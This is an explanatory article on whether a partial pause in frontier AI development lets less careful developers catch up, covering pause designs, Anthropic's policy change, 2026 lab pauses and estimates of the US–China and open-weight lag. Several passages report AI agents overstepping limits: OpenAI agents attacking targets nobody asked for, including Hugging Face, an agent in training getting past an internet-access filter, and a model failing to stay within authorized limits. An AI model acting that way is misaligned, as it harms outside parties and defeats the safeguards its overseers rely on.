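# Whether a partial pause in AI development lets less careful developers catch up

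## The argument that a partial pause backfires

A partial pause in AI development is a halt or slowdown that applies to some developers or countries but not others. Most people who want AI to advance more slowly would like everyone to slow down together, but a rule for everyone is hard to get, and a single company or government can act much sooner. The usual objection to acting alone is that it helps those who don't pause. If the developers who pause are also the most careful, less careful developers could end up with more control over the technology than before.

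### What developers build, and where

The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions that take in text, images or sound and produce text, computer code or instructions for other software. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer gradually adjusts during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is far from one now.

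A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, used to train it. More compute generally gives a more capable model, so proposals for a pause often set a ceiling on it. The ceiling limits capability only roughly, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as researchers find better methods and data, a trend called algorithmic progress. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, estimated in a February 2025 interview (ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*) that this trend cuts costs roughly fourfold per year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today (an assumed price) would cost about $6 million in two years.

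Some developers make open-weight releases, publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, but a rival can still train a weaker model on the stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that American officials and developers accuse Chinese firms of distilling American models without permission. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses "drafting", the cycling term for riding close behind another rider to save effort, to describe a wider set of advantages that includes distillation. A follower can also reuse methods that the leader has already proven, and get similar training data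 for less.

Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the Chinese side, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* lists Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and a few startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Few other countries have the advanced chips, money and specialists all at once. According to the same source, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this matters little while advanced chips and memory remain the bottleneck. Still, the best Chinese models trail the American ones by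 only about half a year on tests, and most Chinese companies release theirs as open weights. So the debate is usually about the United States and China, although the same problem can arise between two companies in one city.

### The premises

Set out in order, the objection to a partial pause runs as follows. Each premise needs a different kind of evidence.

1. The more careful developers are ahead. Testing this takes a measurement of the present gap, along with evidence of the precautions that each developer actually takes.
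2. A pause binds only them. That depends on the terms: who has to stop, which activities stop, and for how long.
3. Everyone else keeps advancing and copying. The history of earlier breakthroughs gives a first idea of how long imitation takes. Better algorithms, more computing power, open-weight releases, distillation and theft then each need an estimate of their own.
4. So the lead shrinks, or passes to people who take fewer precautions. The test is a projection of the gap to the end of the pause.
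5. So the delay raises the danger that its supporters wanted to lower. Someone has to weigh the safety work done during the pause against the risk that a smaller lead adds.

These points alone don't show that a partial pause would backfire. A two-month pause is unlikely to erase a twelve-month lead, and losing even a much smaller lead may be worthwhile if the developers who pause use the time to make their next models safer.

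The argument also assumes that the leading developers are more careful than those who would catch up, an assumption that needs more scrutiny than it usually gets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) made cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and conceded that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, another leading developer. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quoted the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who called Amodei's account of the Chinese threat "groundless". Neither source is neutral, since Amodei runs a competitor of the Chinese firms and Global Times is a state newspaper. The assumption could well be true of some pairs of developers and false of others, and a developer's nationality isn't enough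 to determine which.

A second weak point is the assumption that the leader's pace doesn't affect the followers'. If followers owe much of their progress to drafting, a leader who slows down slows them too. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical in which drafting is worth six months of progress to Chinese developers, and American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months. The Chinese developers then lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance between the two sides may hardly change.

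### Losing the lead, and spreading what already exists

People who warn that a pause will backfire tend to run two harms together.

In one scenario, a less careful developer is first to reach a decisive capability that doesn't exist yet. This might be AI that can carry out AI research with no human help, or something that gives a state a military advantage its rivals can't answer. What matters here is who gets there first, and only a few very well-funded developers are competing. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, put the American lead in this contest at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

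The other harm is that capabilities the leaders already have spread to many more users while the careful developers stand still, even if nobody overtakes them. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos, which 80,000 Hours describes as the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns. The organization expects an equally good Chinese model within months. If the Chinese model's developer published its weights, people whom no government supervises could use their own hardware to run a model with capabilities that a few companies now control. This worry concerns criminals and small groups at least as much as rival states.

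A partial pause can shrink the careful developers' lead even if the less careful developers don't speed up. Suppose the careful developers are six months ahead, pause for four months and then resume at their old speed, while the others continue at a constant speed. The others reach today's frontier in month six, as they would have without the pause, but the careful developers are then only two months ahead instead of six. If the pause lasted nine months, the less careful developers would catch up in month six and be three months ahead when it ended.

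In this example, each month of the pause shortens the lead by a month but doesn't change when an existing capability spreads. Whether the spread does more damage depends on what defenders have ready in month six. They will lack the stronger models they might otherwise have used to find and repair weaknesses, but the leading companies will have had four months in which they could put their staff and computers to work on safeguards instead of the next model. The remedies also differ. Restrictions on chip exports mostly protect a lead, while the useful measures against spread are better security for weights, limits on open release, and defences that are in place before the capability becomes common.

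### From the open letter to the calls of September 2026

The present debate grew out of a proposal for a universal pause. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signatories; the count later passed 31,000.

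*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, addresses the concern that others would catch up. The institute answered that the pause concerned only the largest training runs, that nobody "wins" by building uncontrollable systems, and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It gave no figures for the last claim, which applies only to a short pause, and it conceded in the same document that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months.

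Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay for an online debate in September 2023. Belrose considered the kind of pause that existing governments would plausibly enact. Such a pause would leave out some countries, since each stands to gain wealth and military power by refusing to sign or by cheating. It would probably also leave hardware unrestricted, because the same chips have many other uses. Belrose expected illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries to train models on computers abroad, and the researchers least concerned with safety to take jobs with employers outside the pause. Governments that had not paused would invest more in the hope of overtaking those that had. Their progress would limit how long the pause could last, and the pausing governments would lift the restrictions in a hurry.

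A hurried end to a pause matters because of what Belrose called a hardware overhang. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it doubles four times in ten years, so developers would get 16 times as much for their money after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a twenty-year one. Capabilities could then jump too fast for anyone to notice and correct faults. This worry is separate from less careful developers catching up, since the jump would come partly from the pausing side's own developers. It applies to long pauses, because at the same doubling rate a six-month pause adds about 15 percent and a one-year pause about 32 percent.

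Belrose also disputed the benefits of a pause, arguing that safety researchers learn by testing ideas on current models, so a freeze at the level of GPT-4 would hold back their work too. Belrose acknowledged that these were forecasts, and some were milder than the essay's title suggests. Belrose assumed that AI outside the pause would keep improving at a somewhat slower pace, which softens the claim that everyone else would carry on as before.

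In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that the whole world would pause immediately if the decision were up to him, but that he was much less sure about a partial pause. (He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) One of his worries was that badly drafted rules with many loopholes would in effect make compliance voluntary. People who take the risks seriously would obey and drop out of AI development altogether, while people who don't would race ahead. This can happen within one country, without any foreign rival, because the rule itself drives out the more careful developers.

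Karnofsky thought that an American law against training runs above the level of the day's best models would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no sign of an international agreement, because it would signal to other countries how serious the danger was. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad, given spotty enforcement and a good chance that the next president would cancel it. He held both opinions with little confidence. They depend on whether one country's restraint makes others more likely to follow, and Belrose expected it to make them less likely. Karnofsky also pointed out that a pause on training would not stop stolen weights from growing more dangerous after the theft, which may happen as people find ways to get more out of a finished model without training a new one.

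By February 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, had built the objection into its own rules. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had committed the company to keep the risks of its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, arguing that if one company paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Karnofsky led the work on the new version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Critics commenting on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accused the company of breaking a promise on which people had based career decisions. He replied that his earlier writing had generally allowed for "escape clauses" in case a less scrupulous rival drew close. The argument against pausing alone is convenient for a company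 that wants to keep building, which doesn't make it wrong but is a good reason to ask for quantitative evidence.

Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, the head of the same company, proposed "pacing", which means slowing progress at the frontier without stopping it. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed, and The Indian Express quoted him in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* listed Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who backed more caution. Within days, President Trump raised the old objection, answering that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

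Amodei had accepted much of the objection and used it to set a limit on slowing down. He wrote that democracies can slow down by as much time as they are ahead, but that if they lose more, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard from several people that the United States should first widen its lead and could then be more comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, none of them seemed to have a clear answer.

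## Specifying who stops, what stops and for how long

How large a lead is enough to cover a pause depends on who has to stop, what they have to stop doing, and what ends the pause. A six-week delay at one company and a two-year ban on large training runs across the United States are both partial pauses, but they would help different rivals, and by very different amounts.

### Who has to stop

If one American company stops, its closest competitors are other American companies, but if they all stop, the closest competitors are Chinese. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, gives Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay would erase nearly half of a single company's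 lead over an American competitor. The same delay by every American company would erase between 12 and 23 percent of the lead over China.

A single company can stop on its own, but its competitors don't have to follow. Several companies could agree to slow down together, but competition law may forbid it. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the American government to grant an exemption. A law would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate, which is why Amodei called regulating all American frontier companies the most effective way to pace development. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes that passage and objects that such rules would protect large companies from new competitors.

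An international agreement can also restrict only some AI activities. According to Kumari, Amodei's options for a deal with authoritarian governments range from bans on certain dangerous uses of AI, through testing for acute risks and a global standards body, to a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei thought a broad limit on the pace of development would be much harder to get, because each side could gain so much by breaking it. The easier agreements would not solve the problem of a partial pause, because China could sign a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and still train new models as fast as it can.

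AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with domestic rules and trying to extend them abroad later. One reason it gives is that Chinese companies, which benefit from American companies' progress, would slow down too.

### What they have to stop doing

The 2023 open letter was about training runs. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of that autumn's debate in Astral Codex Ten, found some agreement on how a ban on them would work. Governments would forbid models that used more training compute than GPT-4, permit smaller models and new uses of existing ones, and enforce the rule by tracking high-performance chips. But such a ban can stop very little. Most participants thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Belrose also expected companies to exploit the definition, for instance with models that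 had fewer parameters than GPT-4 but were used more efficiently.

A cap on a company's total computing power is harder to get around. It also covers the smaller experiments through which researchers find better methods and, depending on the wording, the computers used to answer customers' requests.

Some recent proposals instead limit the use of AI in AI research. They target recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models helps to build the next. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, reports that Anthropic now keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would let only about four generations of models a year help to build their successors,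 and a 60-day wait about six. A 14-day wait would allow 26, so Anthropic's own rule probably slows its research only a little.

It is also hard for outsiders to check such a limit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with arms control. Satellites could count the missiles that the SALT treaties capped, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering questions about recipes. For American companies, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, independent specialists who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. The blogger thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that companies have so far given evaluators less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators inside American companies also can't check what happens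 in Chinese data centres.

The mildest option is to let companies keep building but make them wait before releasing each new model. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, since capabilities keep growing inside the company. A release delay also doesn't prevent accidents during development. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI was testing internally, so preventing a repeat would take limits on internal use.

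The table below compares how these options affect the main routes to catching up. It covers only models and methods newer than the start of the pause, because rivals can go on copying whatever is already out. "Opens" means the pause makes a route easier than it would otherwise be, and "closes" means it makes the route harder. The entries are based on reasoning about how each route works, not on measurements.

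| Type of pause | Better algorithms | More computing power | Open-weight releases | Distillation | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company stops training | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| A country stops large training runs | Partly closes | Leaves alone | Closes | Closes | Closes |
| A country caps total computing power | Partly closes | Opens, unless export rules hold | Partly closes | Partly closes | Partly closes |
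| A country limits internal use of new models, including for AI research | Partly closes | Leaves alone | Partly closes | Partly closes | Partly closes |
| A country delays public release | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Closes during the delay | Closes during the delay | Opens |

A pause by one company closes almost none of the routes by which followers catch up, because they can learn from the other leading companies instead. A national limit on training or research closes several, since followers have fewer new American models and methods to copy. A cap on computing power could help rivals if the unused chips end up abroad. A release delay keeps outsiders from distilling or downloading a new model, but during the delay the company holds the weights of a model stronger than any on sale, which gives thieves more reason to steal them. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve more of the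 American lead than limits on computing power would.

The table does not account for researchers moving abroad. If they leave for countries where they can still train large models, as Belrose expected, any national ban on training speeds up rivals' own research.

### What ends the pause

A pause can end on a fixed date, when a regulator is ready, when developers can show that their models are safe enough, or when rivals get too close.

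Alexander called the fixed-date version a simple pause. The organisers of the debate couldn't find anyone to argue for it, although many of the participants had signed the open letter. After the six months, the world is back where it started, except that rivals have had time to catch up and chips have improved. Others in the debate preferred a regulatory pause, which lasts until governments have set up an agency to examine frontier models, much as the American Food and Drug Administration examines medicines. People who expect advanced AI to deceive its examiners, or to be dangerous even during testing, wanted a total stop. Alexander guessed that a total stop might gain a few decades before better algorithms and hardware let people train powerful models on ordinary computers.

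In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet one of the principles he wants in legislation would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until safety and security had improved to match. For a company that reached such a level early, that would be a pause that ended when a condition was met rather than on a set date.

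A pause may last longer or shorter than planned. Matthew Barnett, who also took part in the 2023 debate, warned that a pause could drag on, as some supposedly temporary moratoria have. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, worried that the American government might notice China catching up and end the pause early, and that companies would then use all their accumulated computing power at once. A government that announces a two-year pause is therefore predicting its own behaviour, and rivals will judge for themselves how long the pause will last.

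### Two rules for the length

Alexander used the name "surgical pause" for a plan to pause just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as the lead over rivals allows. The pause comes late because alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, goes better with more advanced models to experiment on. If the West were on the verge of building dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West should pause for slightly less than two years. In theory, a single leading company could do this alone. Alexander wrote that OpenAI and an earlier incarnation of DeepMind had promised to do so, "with varying levels of believability".

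The surgical pause requires good estimates of the leader's lead and of the point at which AI becomes dangerous. For example, a leader that believes it is twelve months ahead might pause for eleven while its followers continue at a constant speed.

- If the followers really need only seven months to reach the paused frontier, they will be four months ahead when the pause ends.
- If they need eighteen months, the leader has given up nearly seven months of safety work that it could have afforded.
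- If the lead is twelve months but the dangerous capability is six months of work further on than the leader thought, the leader will get there with a lead of one month. It has spent the other eleven studying models that weren't the dangerous ones.
- If the leader stops too late, it may already be running a dangerous model internally, and a halt to new training won't affect that model.

Supporters of the surgical pause recommended being very conservative about both quantities. Alexander admitted that this was more a plea to think strategically about timing than a worked-out plan.

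Amodei's rule, that democracies can slow down by as much time as they are ahead, limits the length of the delay but doesn't specify when it should start. It also allows for slowing without stopping. If the leaders work at a fraction *s* of their normal speed, and their followers work at the leaders' normal speed, the leaders lose 1 − *s* months of lead each month. A lead of *L* months then lasts for *L* / (1 − *s*) months. Assuming a nine-month lead, the leaders could stop completely for nine months, work at half speed for eighteen, or work at three-quarters speed for three years. Slowing down instead of stopping spreads the delay over a longer period, but in each case the leaders reach their next models at most nine months later than they would have.

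In September Amodei hoped that slowing down would buy "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In November he put the lead over China at six to twelve months in most cases. If Chinese developers kept their speed, his rule would allow at most a year, or six months if the lower figure is right. Getting two years would require a larger lead, an agreement with China, or evidence that Chinese developers slow down when American ones do. Amodei proposes to enlarge the lead through tighter chip controls and better protection against theft. Kumari reports that he expects these measures to work over three to five years. He also thinks that a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months, so much of the extra lead might come too late for the danger that worries him most.

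Amodei's rule doesn't mention a danger point, but it can still fail if developers misjudge one. Leaders who slow down too early may have no lead left when they reach the capabilities that matter. Amodei replies that the right time has come. He compared studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, he argues, can act on their own, deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. The case for a surgical pause relies on much the same reasoning. Not everyone in 2023 agreed that the models of the time had little to teach researchers, and the few alignment researchers whom Alexander asked said that GPT-4 was already keeping them busy.

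People also disagree about how large the lead is, and what it is a lead in. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States has to be ahead on, by how much and for how long, and thinks Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrated it. Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, especially when judged by whether China could go on to advance the frontier by itself. Their estimates would allow pauses of different lengths under the same rule.

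Both rules also assume that a pause doesn't change the followers' speed, but a follower might respond by speeding up. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which this happens under some conditions. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, how bad losing control of AI would be, and how sure the players are that there is a prize to win. If the leader pauses and the follower races, the follower stops when it comes to expect a worse catastrophe, but not when its supply of chips is cut. The game is simplified, but the result is a reason to share evidence of accidents with rivals as well as restricting their hardware.

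### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic applied the lead rule to itself in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which replaced an unconditional promise to pause with one that depends on the company's lead. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

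Anthropic justified the change with the backfire argument, and Amodei adds an argument about influence in his November essay. He believes other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices, and do so more readily when Anthropic is ahead.

But the new condition may rarely hold. If American companies are usually within a few months of each other, Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead over all of them, and it also has to judge for itself whether it does. The promise applies most clearly when keeping it would hurt Anthropic least. In the November essay, Amodei made a different promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise has no exception for competitors. Thezvi objected that Amodei hadn't explained how the company would come to realize this.

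### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work several times in the nine months after Transformer (2026) published *The end of voluntary pauses*, its article on the new policy.

In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a score. The pause covered training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for deployment, and the largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Competitors kept releasing models that month. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, as 9to5Mac (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, and Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026)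 covered an experimental Chinese model on 21 August.

Anthropic announced a narrower suspension on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. It still released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after the announcement, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model* (2026).

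OpenAI's September pause was much broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved software tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) linked the decision to incidents over the summer. OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed the Journal's report that the company had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't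 reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

Google did not wait, announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google, 2026, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*). Freedom Bunker reports that Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last ranked first on an index of coding agents.

In September, as Infobae pointed out, Anthropic had committed only to letting evaluators in, and had left any slowdown to joint action. At the end of November, it delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI reports that no specific incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. The company also held back general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting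 misuse. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

Amodei reasonably called six weeks "very substantial". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, stopping for six weeks would forgo about as much progress as stopping for twelve weeks would have in 2025.

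Even so, these cases are weak evidence about a pause of a year or more. Competitors released models in those weeks, but they had probably begun training them months before and would have released them anyway. Any effect of OpenAI's pauses on a competitor's plans would show up later and be hard to separate from the effects of other changes. By Amodei's own estimate, the lead could be six months or twelve, and six weeks is much shorter than that uncertainty. During a two-year pause, unlike a two-week halt, researchers could emigrate, governments could redirect national budgets, and followers could run out of recent American models to distill. Some of these changes would speed the followers up and others would slow them down.

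## Measuring how far behind other developers are

Published estimates of the current lead vary widely. SPAR (2026), a small research project, compared three measures of the gap between American and Chinese models in March and found that the largest estimate was nearly five times the smallest. Much of this disagreement arises because analysts are measuring different things.

### From test scores to months

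An analyst first has to decide which followers to measure. If one American company pauses, the gap to its closest competitors is tiny. On 17 July 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 60 and OpenAI's scored 59 on a widely used index run by the firm Artificial Analysis (2026). For a national pause, the relevant followers are Chinese developers. For the spread of dangerous capabilities, the relevant followers are open-weight models from any country, which analysts usually compare with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that the Chinese and open-weight groups overlap heavily.

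The next choice is what to test. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and few benchmarks stay useful for long. Most of them saturate within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which means that the best models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer tell them apart. The paper describes a way to put many benchmarks on one scale, so that analysts can compare models that never took the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, a method in which a score depends on the test-taker's capability and the test's difficulty. In a simple version, a model of capability *C* has an expected score of

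score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the scores that models actually got.

Epoch AI explains that differences between ECI scores are meaningful, though a single score means nothing alone. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete on METR's tests.

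Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gave it an ECI score of 151.60. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had scored slightly lower, at 150.00. The frontier first passed Kimi K2.6's level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45. Kimi K2.6 came out 153 days later, so it was five months behind at release.

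Scores are uncertain, though, so an analyst has to decide what counts as a tie. Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the test results. It treats a follower as level with an earlier model if the follower scores higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples, which is generous to the follower. Under this rule, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, averaged over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. When Epoch required the follower's score to be higher outright, the average rose to six months.

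The average gap over the same period was 8 points. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months. The stricter rule's estimate therefore fits the rest of Epoch's data better than the headline figure of four months.

### Lag and catch-up time

These figures are all lags, meaning the time since the frontier first reached a follower's current level. Someone planning a pause needs the catch-up time, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calls the lag the backward-looking gap and the catch-up time the forward-looking gap.

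Suppose a follower is *G* points behind, the leader has been gaining *v* points a month, and the follower will gain *w* points a month. The lag is *G* / *v* months and the catch-up time is *G* / *w* months, so they are equal only if the follower's future speed matches the leader's past speed. With a gap of 8 points and a leader that gained 14 points a year, the lag is 6.9 months. The follower speeds below are assumptions.

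| Follower's speed | Lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 6.9 months | 9.6 months |
| 14 points a year | 6.9 months | 6.9 months |
| 20 points a year | 6.9 months | 4.8 months |

A lag measures how long a past catch-up took. Kimi K2.6's lag of five months is the time open-weight developers took to reach a level that Google had reached the previous November. It's a good guide to how long the next catch-up will take only if every developer keeps the same pace and the frontier doesn't advance suddenly.

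The frontier jumped in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161, and put Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, at about 155.5 when it appeared on 16 July. Kimi K3 had passed the frontier's level of early 2026, so its lag was only 4.4 to 5.3 months. But Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, and on that trend it would not reach 161 until 23 December, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's announcement. On the trend for Chinese models as a group, catching up would take 11 months from the announcement. An estimate of catch-up time needs to state its starting date, because these two figures fall to about five and eight months when counted from Kimi K3's launch.

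The software nonprofit Mozilla got the opposite result in September. It used METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla put open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones. It found that time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed models. On those figures, closed models are 0.8 doublings ahead. If both rates held, open-weight models would reach the closed models' current level in 3.1 months and overtake them in less than a year.

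That conclusion depends heavily on how fast closed models improve. Scaling01 puts the frontier's doubling time at about four months, which would make the open models' catch-up time 4.3 months, almost the same as the lag. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

### What the estimates say

Epoch AI has published the longest series of estimates. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models had trailed the most capable models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch's average for Chinese models over nearly the same years was seven months, ranging from four to 14. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

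The Chinese lag was twice the open-weight lag, although the two groups are very similar. This is partly because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, matched the best closed model in 2024 and eliminated the open-weight gap for a while. Epoch also used different rules for ties. It counted Chinese models as level only if they came within one point, while open-weight models needed only to be statistically indistinguishable from the model they were compared with.

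Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap for cyberattacks separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software vulnerability. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, four months earlier.

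AISI also tested models on ranges, simulated computer networks that the models had to break into without help. One range requires a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this range as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

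In October Epoch AI put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on its own cyber index (*Open-weight models*). The most recent count of any kind, from 3 December, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Raschka (2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached its score on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis also builds with item response theory.

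| Date of estimate | Followers | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open-weight models since 2023 | ECI | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Data to December 2025 | Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Open-weight models since January | ECI | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
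| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models | Time horizon, fitted by Mozilla | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 93 days | Raschka |
| 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | Progress Index | 177 days | Raschka |

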